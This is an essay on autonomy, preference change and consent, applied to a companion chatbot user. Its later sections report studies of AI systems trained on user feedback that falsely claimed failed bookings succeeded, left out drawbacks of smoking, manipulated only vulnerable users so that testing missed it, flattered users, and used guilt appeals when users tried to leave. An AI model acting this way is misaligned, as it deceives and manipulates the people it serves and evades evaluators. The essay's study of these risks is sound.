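In the cases so far, a later self has approved of something that an earlier self might have rejected. Sometimes the earlier self foresees the change and tries to prevent it. Pettigrew examines this with the example of a person who logs on to social media at work. In the table, ">" means "preferred to".

| Time | Ranking if the person logs on | Ranking if the person stays off |
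|---|---|---|
| 1:00 | Five minutes > none > thirty | Five minutes > none > thirty |
| 1:05 | Thirty minutes > five > none | Five minutes > none > thirty |
| 1:31 | Five minutes > none > thirty | Five minutes > none > thirty |

At one o'clock, the person can get the best outcome only by logging on. But once online they will want to stay, and they will stay for thirty minutes, the outcome they ranked last beforehand and will rank last again afterwards.

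Decision theorists have proposed several responses. A "sophisticated" chooser predicts the change, treats logging on as choosing thirty minutes, and stays off. This avoids the worst outcome but also rules out the best. A "resolute" chooser plans to log off after five minutes and does so. Pettigrew objects that always sticking to the plan would prevent people from ever acting on new preferences, since someone who once made a plan for their whole life could never revise it.

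The person can also bind themselves by installing an app at 12:59 that will log them off after five minutes. They then get five minutes online, but have to put up with any expense or bother from the app. Installing it is worthwhile if they prefer this to no time online.

Many people seem to want this kind of help. In Sunstein's online survey of about 200 people, 70% said they had some problem with self-control. But binding has a drawback that Pettigrew thinks theories of autonomy must explain. On many of these theories, taking away an option that someone would have chosen reduces their autonomy, and the app does this to the person at 1:05. We can say that the person as a whole is still in charge, because they steered the afternoon in a way they mostly endorse. This is convincing for a half-hour lapse, but less so if the later self will be around for thirty years.

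### Ulysses contracts and the young Russian

A Ulysses contract is an instruction that tells other people to override one's later wishes. A woman with bipolar disorder, for example, might write while well that her doctors should treat her during her next manic episode even if she refuses. Her gratitude after treatment would be weak evidence on its own that overriding her was justified, because the treatment helps to produce it. Her earlier written instruction makes the case much stronger.

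Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, explains when such an arrangement binds the people who agree to it. If you promise never to give me cigarettes, my begging for one does not release you, because addiction clouds my judgement, as extreme pain or stress can. But most people believe that someone of sound mind can always release others from a promise made to them, whatever the promise said. Parfit compares this to a general who orders troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later contrary order. If the general then orders a retreat, the troops should obey the second order.

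On this view, a Ulysses contract has authority when something temporary has impaired the person's judgement, but very little when the person has simply changed their mind. Somebody has to decide which has happened, and a well-written contract makes this easier by naming signs that others can observe, such as three nights without sleep and a sudden spending spree, and by limiting how long the override can last. A contract that said "ignore me if I stop caring about my career" would let others treat a change in the person's values as an illness.

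Parfit's best-known example concerns a disagreement of this kind. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in a few years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks for it. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is "his corrupted later self". In middle age, while of sound mind, he asks for her consent and tells her that he releases her from the promise.

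Parfit thinks the wife can reasonably believe that her husband has no power to release her from her promise. She made it to the young man she loved, and she sees that man as gone, much as if he had died. This fits Parfit's psychological theory of identity, in which the connections between earlier and later selves can be stronger or weaker. Parfit finds it plausible that a commitment weakens as these connections weaken.

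Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that Parfit applies this idea selectively. If people can bind only their present selves, the young man has no right to give away land that a later self will inherit. The wife has presumably changed over twenty years too, so her promise may have lapsed. If the young husband counts as dead, their marriage has also ended, because a standard marriage vow ends at death. She is then his widow, but the document requires the consent of his wife. Beck adds that the husband has lost his socialism but not all of his memories, projects and character, so he should keep at least some of his power to release her.

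These objections count strongly against treating earlier and later selves as separate parties to a contract. The wife might still have good reasons to refuse, since she may share the old ideals, or the peasants may have planned their lives around the gift. But those reasons don't depend on the young man's authority over the older one. The young man's request that she regard any later change as corruption shows how strongly he felt, but not that he was right, since the older man could just as sincerely call the change growing up.

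Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, argues that people whose core principles have changed may abandon their earlier selves' plans, and would be acting inauthentically if they carried on out of obedience. Viganò also holds that the earlier self should not destroy what any later self would need to live by its own principles, such as health and a basic education. A teenager may train to be a professional athlete, for example, but should also get enough schooling to do something else.

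Dementia is a harder case than mania or a change of politics, because the person's judgement is impaired and will not recover. Suppose a man once wrote that he wanted no life-prolonging treatment if he became demented, and now seems to enjoy his days. He can't legally change the instruction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if he has become someone new, holding him to the instruction is like holding him to another person's wishes. Even if he is still the same person, the instruction has less support than one written before a manic episode, because he will never recover and be able to confirm it.

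### Is it a fault not to bind oneself?

If people can foresee that they will want something harmful, they may be at fault for not guarding against it. Parfit argues that great imprudence is morally wrong even when it hurts nobody else. He describes a boy who starts smoking, knowing but hardly caring that it may kill him painfully in fifty years. Parfit compares the boy's future self to a member of a future generation, who has no vote and can't defend himself, and thinks we should not do to our future selves what it would be wrong to do to others. Viganò similarly holds people responsible to their later selves for the foreseeable effects of their choices.

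Neither argument supports a general duty to bind oneself. Binding restricts the later self too, so some ways of doing it would be wrong on Viganò's own theory. Losing half an hour to social media is not a moral failing, even if an app could have prevented it. The case for a duty is stronger when the harm is serious, the person has good reason to expect the temptation, and the precaution is easy to take and to undo.

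The case for taking precautions against a known weakness is stronger when someone else will bear the harm. A man who always sleeps through his alarm, and who has promised to drive a friend to hospital at six, should ask someone to wake him. Similarly, if Noor knew by the eighth month how hard it was to end a conversation, Noor should have set a time limit that evening or asked the sister to phone. Doing neither would be ordinary carelessness towards the sister.

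### Which combinations are strong evidence

Earlier acceptance, later approval and an open process of preference formation can each occur without the others. A process is open here if the person could notice what was changing them, assess it and stop it.

| Accepted beforehand? | Approved afterwards? | Open process? | Evidence that the preference is the person's own | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
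| Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong | Someone sets out to appreciate wine and comes to love it |
| No | Yes | Yes | Fairly strong | A father did not plan to have a child but comes to love being a parent |
| Yes | Yes | No | Moderate at best | A user hopes to enjoy an app, and does so because of a hidden feature |
| No | Yes | No | Weak | A covert campaign persuades a man to adopt |
| Yes | No | Yes | Weak | A teenager learns to like cigarettes and now longs to quit |

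An open process adds the most weight to later approval, because it lets the person disapprove before the change is complete. The approval of the father whose child was unplanned therefore counts for more than that of the man whom the government tricked, although neither wanted a child beforehand and both love the one they have. Earlier acceptance can partly make up for a process that was not open, but only if the person accepted something close to the change that took place. For example, someone who hoped to enjoy an app has not thereby accepted coming to prefer it to their friends.

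Noor's case falls between those of the unplanned father and the man in the covert campaign. Noor did not accept the new preference at sign-up but approves of it now. Noor could assess the chatbot's patience and humour, but not any feature the company kept hidden. Noor's approval would be much better evidence if it survived a full explanation of how the product works, followed by a few weeks spent with friends and without the chatbot.

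## Consent to being changed

The company could have done wrong by producing Noor's new preference, even if that preference is now Noor's own. Whether Noor's agreement to use the chatbot is a defence depends on what consent does and what makes it valid.

Consent can make an act permissible that would otherwise wrong the person consenting. Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, quotes the legal philosopher Hurd, whose examples include consent turning a trespass into a dinner party and a theft into a gift.

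Consent does not make an act good for the person who agrees to it. In one of Jacobs's examples, a drunk first-time gambler bets his life savings on a single spin of the roulette wheel. If he loses, the casino may keep the money, although the loss ruins him. A surgeon who removes a tumour against a competent patient's wishes wrongs the patient, even if the operation adds ten years to the patient's life. So evidence that Noor is happier or worse off would not show whether the company had Noor's valid consent.

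### What makes consent valid

Most of the work on valid consent concerns medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes informed consent as consent that is informed and voluntary and comes from someone able to decide. Adding limits on what a permission covers and how long it lasts gives five conditions:

1. Competence: the person is able to make this particular decision.
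2. Adequate understanding: the person grasps the facts that matter to it.
3. Voluntariness: nobody forces or controls the choice.
4. Definite scope: the permission covers a particular act under a particular description.
5. Withdrawal: the person can end the permission.

Competence can vary from one decision to the next. *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine* (Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon, 2023) explains that British doctors test competence by asking whether a patient can understand the relevant information, retain it, use it and communicate a decision. Someone with dementia might pass this test for pain relief and fail it for long-term medication. Doctors must presume that patients are competent unless they can show an impairment. Loneliness isn't an impairment, so Noor almost certainly passes the test.

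A patient can give valid consent without knowing the size of the needle, but not without knowing about a high risk of infertility. Lying about such a risk or concealing it makes the consent invalid. But people can give informed consent to a trial whose side effects nobody knows, if they are unknown only because the research is at an early stage. A company that has no idea whether its chatbot changes people is therefore in a better position to obtain informed consent than one with an unpublished study showing that it does. This probably doesn't hold for a company that deliberately avoided finding out.

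Consent to one operation doesn't permit the surgeon to remove an infected appendix discovered during it. Consent also depends on how what is offered is described. Someone who agrees to "conversation practice" has not agreed to "a companion you may come to prefer to your friends", even if both phrases describe the same product.

Research volunteers may leave a study at any point, whatever they agreed to at the start. One explanation is that researchers would otherwise have arbitrary control over them. A gambler can't take back a roulette bet once the ball has landed, so the ability to withdraw matters mainly when the other party keeps acting on the person, as a chatbot does with someone who uses it every evening.

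The conditions for consent apply more strictly in some settings than in others. Someone who orders champagne in a nightclub without asking the price has agreed to pay for it. Doctors must meet a higher standard because patients know less than doctors do and are giving up rights over their own bodies. Noor bought the chatbot much as people buy champagne, but its effect on Noor may be more like a therapist's, so it is hard to say which standard its maker should meet.

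### The case against informed consent to transformation

Philosophers have debated consent to being changed most closely in the case of psychedelic therapy, in which a patient takes a drug such as psilocybin or LSD as part of psychotherapy. Jacobs cites an early pooled analysis of psilocybin studies in which 18% of participants said their values had changed for the better and 5% said they had changed for the worse. In the same analysis, 25% said their relationships with other people had improved and 7% said they had worsened. In another study, smokers who had tried to quit about seven times on average took psilocybin to help them stop. Those who succeeded often said that quitting was one of the least important results.

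Jacobs starts from two things that informed consent does in medicine. It authorizes the treatment, so that the doctor does not violate the patient's rights. It also helps patients choose what fits their values, so that a woman who badly wants children doesn't unknowingly accept a treatment likely to make her sterile. The argument then runs:

1. To give informed consent, patients must understand the important facts well enough to judge whether the treatment fits their values.
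2. The important facts include what the drug experience is like and what the patient may care about afterwards.
3. For the reasons Paul gives, patients cannot know these things beforehand.
4. So patients cannot give informed consent to the transformative part of the treatment.

Jacobs thinks people can authorize a treatment that will change them even though they can't weigh the result against their values. Someone might, perhaps unwisely, pay $20 to roll a die without knowing how many sides it has or what the prize is, but the choice would still be their own. Jacobs thinks people can meet even medicine's higher standard for authorizing treatment if they prepare carefully, including by talking with former patients.

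Jacobs does not want to ban the therapy, and points out that going without treatment can also transform people. In Jacobs's view, clinicians should warn patients that the session may be among the most meaningful experiences of their lives, that not everyone finds the changes positive, and that the illness they came with may later seem minor. Clinicians should perhaps also stop calling the agreement "informed consent".

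On Jacobs's account, patients can still authorize a change they can't imagine, and their authorization removes the wrong. They do lack the help in choosing well that doctors owe them, but most sellers owe their customers much less. If Jacobs is right, a company does not lack permission merely because its users couldn't imagine how they would change. Its critics have to find some other fault, such as concealment.

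### Consenting to what one cannot imagine

The bioethicists Smith and Sisti, whom Jacobs discusses, propose an "enhanced" consent process in which clinicians tell patients, for example, that psychedelics may make them more spiritual. They think this can be enough, because people validly consent to marriage, new jobs and ordinary psychotherapy without being able to imagine them fully. Jacobs replies that clinicians, unlike spouses, have a professional duty of care towards a vulnerable patient. Villiger (2024), in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, adds that most of the changes Smith and Sisti compare to psychedelics are slow or reversible. Someone who dislikes a new city can move back, but a patient can't undo a psychedelic session that changed their outlook. These are good reasons to take more care over consent to psychedelics, but they don't show that consent requires imagining the result.

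Villiger thinks many patients can give informed consent even by Jacobs's standard, because they know what they want to leave behind. Paul describes a saxophonist, blind from birth, who is considering surgery that would let him see. He has built his music and his life around his blindness, so he has a great deal to lose. A severely depressed patient, by contrast, wants to be rid of their present outlook and can't recover unless it changes. If there is good evidence that improvement is likely and serious harm is rare, this patient doesn't have to imagine the drug's effects to give informed consent. Villiger cites a meta-analysis in which 57% of patients responded to treatment and 45% went into remission. In studies at Johns Hopkins University, 0.9% of 250 participants had negative symptoms after their sessions.

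Villiger accepts that these results come from small, closely supervised trials that excluded people with psychotic or bipolar disorders. The argument also doesn't fit many smokers, since smoking may not make their lives bad enough. Quitting came to seem unimportant to them, which suggests they had not understood what the treatment would mean.

For people who are seriously ill, this is a strong reply. But the figures mostly concern symptoms, and a patient could recover from depression and also stop caring about a marriage. Judging by the 5% and 7% in the pooled analysis, unwelcome changes in values and relationships seem more common than negative symptoms. Both figures may be too low, since people whose values have changed may no longer mind. Wanting to leave a bad state also doesn't establish which new state a person has agreed to. Noor wanted to be less lonely, and a product could achieve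 this by helping Noor make friends or by making Noor care less about having any.

In *Transient or transformative?* (2026), Chiara Caporuscio argues that the drug session usually only begins the transformation, which patients must complete through their own sober choices. Her *The trip is not the transformation* calls the session an epiphany and compares the whole process to gradually falling in love. In a study of retreats that used ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew, participants reported inner transformations that their friends and families did not observe. If the lasting change comes from sober choices, the person who signs the consent form is continuous enough with the person who later changes for the consent to count.

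Interviews offer some support for this. For *A Transformative Trip?*, Neitzke-Spruill, Beit and colleagues (2024) interviewed people who had attended psychedelic retreats. All but one reported some change, most often in their behaviour. They had felt able to decide beforehand, partly because they had looked for information, and several said they had become better at making changes in their lives. But they were judging their earlier decision after they had changed.

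Caporuscio's reply works only if the later choices are fairly independent of the original influence. In therapy the drug wears off, although Villiger notes that people may remain more suggestible for some time. Noor talks to the chatbot every evening, so Noor has no similar break from its influence in which to decide what to do about each conversation. The reply is therefore least useful for products that people use daily.

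### When one side has the expertise

Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon think transformative choices are especially troubling in medicine because patients depend on clinicians who know more about the treatment, carry it out and can influence the decision. In one of their cases, surgeons remove a cancer from a patient's mouth and rebuild the area with skin from the forearm. Beforehand, they explain in depth how this will affect eating and speaking, and they answer the patient's questions. Six months after the operation, the patient is miserable and resentful. The patient agrees that the surgeons gave fair warning, but struggles to say what is wrong.

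According to Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon, the clinician faces a dilemma. If the choice is ordinary, some amount of information should be enough, but the patient can't learn from any amount what the new life will be like. If the choice is transformative, the usual guidance doesn't explain how the clinician can help. Longer disclosures won't solve this, because the patient's problem isn't a lack of facts. Requiring less understanding would leave patients open to suggestion. The order of the options might determine what they choose, or a clinician with something to gain might describe one option simply and present it among confusing alternatives.

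The cancer case is weak evidence that consent fails. The alternative was probably a painful death, and the patient's later unhappiness doesn't invalidate the consent, just as losing at roulette doesn't invalidate a bet. The point about suggestion is more important. People who can't judge an outcome for themselves rely on whoever describes it to them, so the less they can foresee, the more it matters that this person is honest and has nothing to gain. *Ethical issues with psychedelic-assisted treatments in psychiatry* (Caporuscio, Poppe and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar worry about therapists, whose beliefs can influence patients in a suggestible state.

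### Agreeing to a risk, to a change or to being steered

People can consent to a risk of change without knowing its direction, as patients who take psychedelics and students who spend a year abroad do. To consent, they need to know that the risk exists and roughly how serious it is. But their consent doesn't cover every way someone might change them. A student who accepts that a year abroad may change their beliefs has not agreed to let the host family secretly campaign to convert them.

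Consent to a kind of change is more specific. Jacobs mentions fertility treatment and gender-affirming procedures, in which the change is the purpose. These patients know what change they want and can tell if the treatment has failed. Their consent doesn't cover other changes the clinic might want to make.

Consent to being steered is harder to define, because the party doing the steering adjusts to how the person responds, so nobody can list the steps beforehand. The person most needs to know the aim. Two therapists might both adapt each session to the patient, but one wants the patient to stop needing therapy, while the other, who charges by the session, wants the patient never to leave. A patient who knows only that the sessions are "personalized" has not consented to the second therapist's aim.

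Knowing that a system is meant to influence you may not be enough to resist it. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) discuss social robots, which use humanlike speech and gestures, in *Knowledge Isn't Power*. They suggest that people may respond socially to robots even when they know how the robots work, just as film audiences become attached to characters they know are fictional. In one experiment they describe, people helped a robot for nearly 30% longer when it followed a script matched to their cultural background. They also imagine a sales robot that reads a customer's face and social media posts and adapts its pitch on the spot. The argument applies less directly to chatbots, since people tend to react more strongly to a robot in the room than to a character on a screen.

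Consent to an influence can be valid even when the person can't resist it. Surgical patients can't resist an anaesthetic, yet they routinely consent to it. But the anaesthetist has a narrow aim that the patient shares, and the effect ends after a few hours. If people can't be expected to resist an influence, limits on its purpose and duration have to protect them.

By signing up, Noor agreed to one kind of change, becoming better at conversation, and perhaps accepted some risk of others. Whether Noor also agreed to being steered depends on whether Noor knew that the chatbot would adapt and for what purpose.

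### Renewing consent

When a change takes months, nobody can describe all of it at the start. A single agreement must then either cover very little or permit changes nobody has described. The natural solution is to ask again at each stage. Villiger counts the chance to reconsider and stop after each part as an advantage of slow changes. Similarly, therapists who see patients for years can tell them about changes as they emerge.

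Jacobs quotes a warning about consenting to be changed from Saks and Golshan, who write about psychoanalysis. Patients often direct powerful feelings from other relationships at their analyst, and then they may no longer be free to accept or decline. Saks and Golshan compare this to a religious conversion. People may imagine they could return to their old selves if they disliked the new faith, but after converting they don't want to, and "It is too late to go back."

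Renewing consent is meant to check the influence, but if the influence produced the wish to continue, renewal has the same weakness as later approval. Renewal can still count when a person's will has changed, since people changed by a happy marriage can reaffirm their vows. Like approval, it counts for more if the process is open or if the person has kept enough of their old values to object.

A lack of capacity or information undermines an agreement more than a refusal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a "no" to a bodily intervention often counts even when the patient lacks the capacity or information for an autonomous "yes". Likewise, if Noor cancels in the eighth month, the company should stop at once, however much the chatbot has affected Noor's judgement, but if Noor renews, the renewal may give the company little additional permission.

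Jacobs mentions that some underground psychedelic practitioners ask clients twice for permission to touch them, once before they take the drug and again while they are feeling its effects. The two answers together are better than either alone, because clients have clear heads beforehand but don't know how the touch will feel, and by the time they know, they are highly suggestible.

A company could do something similar over a longer period. In the first month, Noor could list unwelcome changes, such as seeing friends less than once a week. If one happened, the company could show Noor the list and ask again. As with a Ulysses contract, the earlier answer shouldn't override a sincere change of mind, but a conflict between the two answers would be a good reason to pause or talk to someone with no stake in the subscription.

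### The autonomy trap

Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, describe an "autonomy trap", in which agreeing to the use of one's data in AI can undermine the freedom that consent is supposed to express. In one of their examples, people let a lender collect their financial histories, and an algorithm trained on such data later classes some of them as bad risks, which limits their access to credit, housing or jobs. They also describe problems of scope and time. A voice actor who records audiobooks can't foresee everything a system might later say in that voice. The actor also can't easily withdraw, because removing a recording's influence from a trained model is difficult. Pistilli and Trevelin use the term "consent decay" for the way the original permission has less to do with how others use the data as time passes.

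Pistilli and Trevelin write about data, not chatbots that change their users. The idea of a trap could still apply to Noor, whose agreement in the first month began a process that made later refusal less likely.

Taken literally, the argument that people can't consent to a choice that narrows their later choices would also rule out consent to marriage. Marrying closes off other ways of living and changes what both people want in ways they can't foresee. Few people conclude that nobody can consent to it, since making lasting commitments is one of the main ways people use their autonomy. Narrowing later choices therefore doesn't invalidate consent by itself.

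The comparison with marriage helps to identify what else would have to be wrong with an app's influence on its users. A wedding shows a couple that they are taking on a serious commitment, whereas a person who downloads an app to practise small talk may have no idea that anything important is at stake. Spouses also influence each other and both have something to lose, while a company can change its users without being changed in return. Even marriage doesn't give blanket permission, since each spouse keeps the right to refuse sex on any occasion.

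Noor can probably cancel the chatbot in a few minutes, while a divorce can take months and the voice actor may never get the recordings out of the model. Easier withdrawal is an advantage of the chatbot, but it protects only users who still want to leave.

The idea of a trap is therefore most convincing where the narrowing is hidden, one-sided or hard to reverse. Suppose one spouse secretly studied thousands of other marriages to learn what makes people give up their friends, then used the results on the other spouse every evening. The other spouse's consent to the marriage would not extend to being influenced in this way.

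## How AI systems come to change what users want

Training a company's chatbot to earn good feedback may be enough for it to change what Noor wants, even if the company does not study Noor in secret or want Noor to see less of friends. This would be a preference shift, which is a change in a user's wants caused by interacting with a system.

### When changing the user pays

Developers train many chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains, they give the model a prompt, rate its responses using "reward signals", and adjust the model to make highly rated responses more likely. Some ratings come from paid annotators and others from users, who press a thumbs-up button, keep chatting or come back the next day.

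A user's feedback depends on the response and on the user's current tastes, which earlier sessions may have shaped. A system can therefore raise its score either by matching its responses to those tastes or by shifting them towards something easier to satisfy. Reinforcement learning favours whichever raises the score more, because it optimises only the score.

Suppose a chatbot has ten sessions with a user, who scores each one by their preferences at the time. If the chatbot serves the user's existing tastes, every session scores 6. If it cultivates a new taste, the first three sessions score only 4 each, while the user is getting used to it, and the other seven score 9 each.

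| Course | Sessions 1–3 | Sessions 4–10 | Total by preferences at the time | Total by starting preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve existing tastes | 6 each | 6 each | 60 | 60 |
| Cultivate a new taste | 4 each | 9 each | 75 | 33 |

The optimiser, the part of training that searches for the highest total, selects cultivation, which scores 3 × 4 + 7 × 9 = 75. Nobody at the company has to want the user to acquire the new taste, or even know about it. Someone watching the scores would see a dip followed by a lasting improvement, and might well conclude that the product had got better. But by the user's starting preferences, each of the last seven sessions is worth only 3, so the whole course is worth 3 × 4 + 7 × 3 = 33, little more than half of what the user could have had.

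Whether an optimiser chooses cultivation depends on how many sessions it counts. After four sessions, cultivation has a total of 21, compared with 24 without it. The totals are equal at 30 after five sessions, and cultivation leads from the sixth. An optimiser that counted only the current session would choose the immediate 6 and never start cultivation.

### Approval as the reward

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on what a model learns when users' approval is the reward. The researchers took a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, a booking tool failed and users gave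 bad ratings if they heard about the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel.

Another setting was more like the ten-session example, because influencing users at one point raised their later ratings. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they tried it, they enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.

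In a third, therapy-like setting, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and behaved normally with everyone else, so testing it with a typical user would have found nothing wrong. Using another model to filter bad conversations out of the training data helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

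The researchers chose these settings because they expected problems, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. The results are good evidence that a model can learn manipulative tactics that nobody programmed, but much weaker evidence that real products give users new tastes over months, since the simulated users had no long-term tastes to change.

A milder version of the problem occurred in ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind it at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company's early assessment was that several changes had together caused this behaviour by weakening the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert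 testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, partly because the small group of users who had tried it liked it.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help with flattery that users soon tire of, but it could make cultivation more likely, because in the ten-session example the changed user is more satisfied in the long term.

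### Formal models of influenceable preferences

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the general formal treatment of this problem. It extends the Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in steps. At each step of the standard model, the world is in some state, the system acts, the state changes, and a fixed reward function scores what happened. The extended version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, adds the person's "cognitive state", written θ, which includes any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how the person evaluates things. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world.

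When θ can change, the instruction "maximise the reward" is incomplete until someone specifies which θ to use to calculate the reward. The table applies four of the options that Carroll and colleagues discuss to the ten-session example.

| Which preferences count | Serving | Cultivating | What the optimiser favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those held at each session | 60 | 75 | Cultivating |
| Those held at the start | 60 | 33 | Serving |
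| Those held at the end | 60 | 90, if the changed user would give all ten sessions a 9 | Cultivating |
| Those held now, counting only the current session | 6 | 4 | Serving |

Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to the first option, since they count clicks as they happen. In one of the paper's examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. The first showing scores −100 but makes him a believer, and each later one scores +100. The best policy over any run longer than two steps is to convert him. The paper also proves a more general result for simple cases in which preferences can change once and can't change back. If the best long-run average score is higher after the change than without it, influence is optimal over a long enough period. In the ten-session example, the averages are 9 with the change and 6 without it, so influence would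 be optimal in a long enough relationship even if the early scores were very low.

Scoring everything by the starting preferences also has problems, though it seems safer. If Bob is already a believer when training begins, the system will keep him one and pull him back if he starts to doubt. Such a system can also change people in ways they come to hate. Derek, an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition will push him into a life he then can't stand.

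Judging outcomes by users' final preferences gives the system the most freedom to change people, and has the weakness of any test that relies on later approval. Counting only the current session prevents the system from slowly cultivating preferences, but encourages clickbait, which gets a click now and reduces trust later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all and find that each either permits influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be very useful.

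### Limits on influence and the choice of baseline

A developer could limit how far a system shifts users' preferences without deciding which preferences should count. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) did this by predicting the shifts a recommender would cause and penalising it for departing from "safe shifts". In its tests, penalised recommenders stayed closer to the safe shifts.

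Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn the idea into a constraint. They compare the preferences a person would be expected to have at time *t* under the system with those expected under a baseline, and call the distance between them Δ(*t*). The constraint has two parts:

1. The sum of Δ(*t*) over the whole period must not exceed a budget, *B*.
2. Δ(*t*) must not exceed a maximum, δ, at any time.

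When we can't observe preferences, we can compare behaviour instead. Suppose we measure Noor's shift by how many evenings a month have moved from friends to the chatbot, and that none would have moved without the chatbot. The gap is 2 evenings in the first month and grows by 2 each month, reaching 16 in the eighth. The running total is 30 evenings after five months and 42 after six, so a budget of 40 would run out in the sixth month.

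Kanwal and Tran describe the second part as a limit on speed, but as written it limits the size of the gap at any one time, so it can stop even a slow change. With a maximum gap of 10, Noor's shift would have to stop after the fifth month, whereas a speed limit of three evenings a month would allow all of it. The constraint also compares averages, so it could miss a system that was equally likely to make someone much more or much less sociable.

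This depends on the baseline, which Kanwal and Tran say may be minimal intervention in some settings and what a human tutor would do in education. Suppose that by the eighth month, a good conversation tutor would have led Noor to spend four more evenings a month with friends, while a typical rival app would have led to fourteen fewer.

| Baseline for Noor's eighth month | Gap |
|---|---|
| No chatbot, with evenings unchanged | 16 |
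| A good human tutor | 20 |
| A typical rival app | 2 |

The same product looks harmless or alarming depending on the row. Better data could improve the estimate in each row but would not help us decide which row to use. Choosing the rival app means accepting the industry's current practice as normal. Choosing the tutor means judging that someone who pays for conversation practice should get help dealing with people. Even choosing "no chatbot" means treating whatever would have happened anyway as acceptable, although Noor was lonely. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention fails when existing preferences involve harms such as addiction. Under that baseline, a system that helped a heavy drinker stop would use up its budget by doing so.

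The most cautious objective in Carroll and colleagues' paper has the same difficulty. It permits a policy only if the policy is at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Often only inaction passes, but the test can also be too easy to pass. Suppose the user in the ten-session example would otherwise have spent those sessions alone, each worth 2 by the starting preferences. By those preferences, inaction is worth 20 and cultivation 33, so cultivation passes if the changed user also prefers it to inaction. But cultivation is still worth 27 points less, by the starting preferences, than a chatbot that served the user's existing tastes.

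Carroll and colleagues point out that we may judge the same numbers differently if the story behind them changes. If Bob's system had introduced him to difficult music that he hated at first and then loved, many people would welcome its influence. The mathematics can show that a system has an incentive to change someone, but we need other grounds to judge whether the change is acceptable.

Leaving people's preferences alone isn't neutral either. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, warns that a system may satisfy people's current values so comfortably that they never reconsider them. It may also gradually shift their preferences in directions that suit its maker, which Gârbacea calls "preference laundering". Gârbacea still favours personalisation, because a model trained on average preferences pushes everyone towards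 the majority's. As a compromise, Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", which lets a system adapt its tone and level of detail freely but keeps factual accuracy and safety the same for everyone. This would prevent some abuses but do less for Noor, since a chatbot that adapted only its manner could still become more appealing than friends.

### Features that build dependence and attachment

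A person is dependent on a system when they find it hard to rely on it less, or when losing it leaves them less able to do what they could do before. Attachment is an emotional bond, which people show by seeking the system out and becoming distressed when they lose it. Several features of companion chatbots can encourage both.

Agreeing with users is perhaps the simplest way AI systems come to change what they want. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions at ages 18 to 25, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that retreating was a smart way to protect herself, and she began to trust it more and ask for its opinion more often. A friend might have said the same thing once, but would probably have disagreed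 with her about something else soon afterward.

Memory makes agreement more personal. The same woman felt that her companion cared about her because it brought up small details from days before. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) treats it as an explicit design choice whether, when and how a companion uses a person's history, since users may welcome continuity but dislike some reminders. Memory also makes it harder to switch products, because a new companion has no record of the user.

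In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classed as relevant to teenagers. They explain how an AI companion's features combine. Quick, fitting replies make it seem present, memory gives the relationship a past, and an apparent personality gives the user someone to have the relationship with. Users who knew the companion was artificial still described guilt and grief.

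Simulated affection often includes simulated need. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants woke up each day to repeated questions about whether she really loved her companion, and the questions continued however she answered. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that such messages appeal to people's wish to look after those who seem distressed, which is separate from their wish for comfort. A user who leaves must then both give up a source of comfort and abandon someone who appears to need them. De Freitas cites an audit of five companion platforms, all of which used tactics such as guilt appeals when users tried to leave.

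An AI companion is also always available. Friends sleep, work, have their own troubles and sometimes judge. Pets are available and don't judge, but they can't discuss a bad day. De Freitas suggests that AI companions produce unusually strong attachment because they combine qualities that people otherwise find separately.

Finally, the interaction has no built-in end. Chen and Hiniker's participants described companions that followed nearly every message with another question, even when the conversation had reached a natural stopping point. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, point out that the relationship itself can also last indefinitely, and that a user may feel guilty about deleting the companion. They note that designers could provide an ending. For example, some Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, grew up, found a partner and left home.

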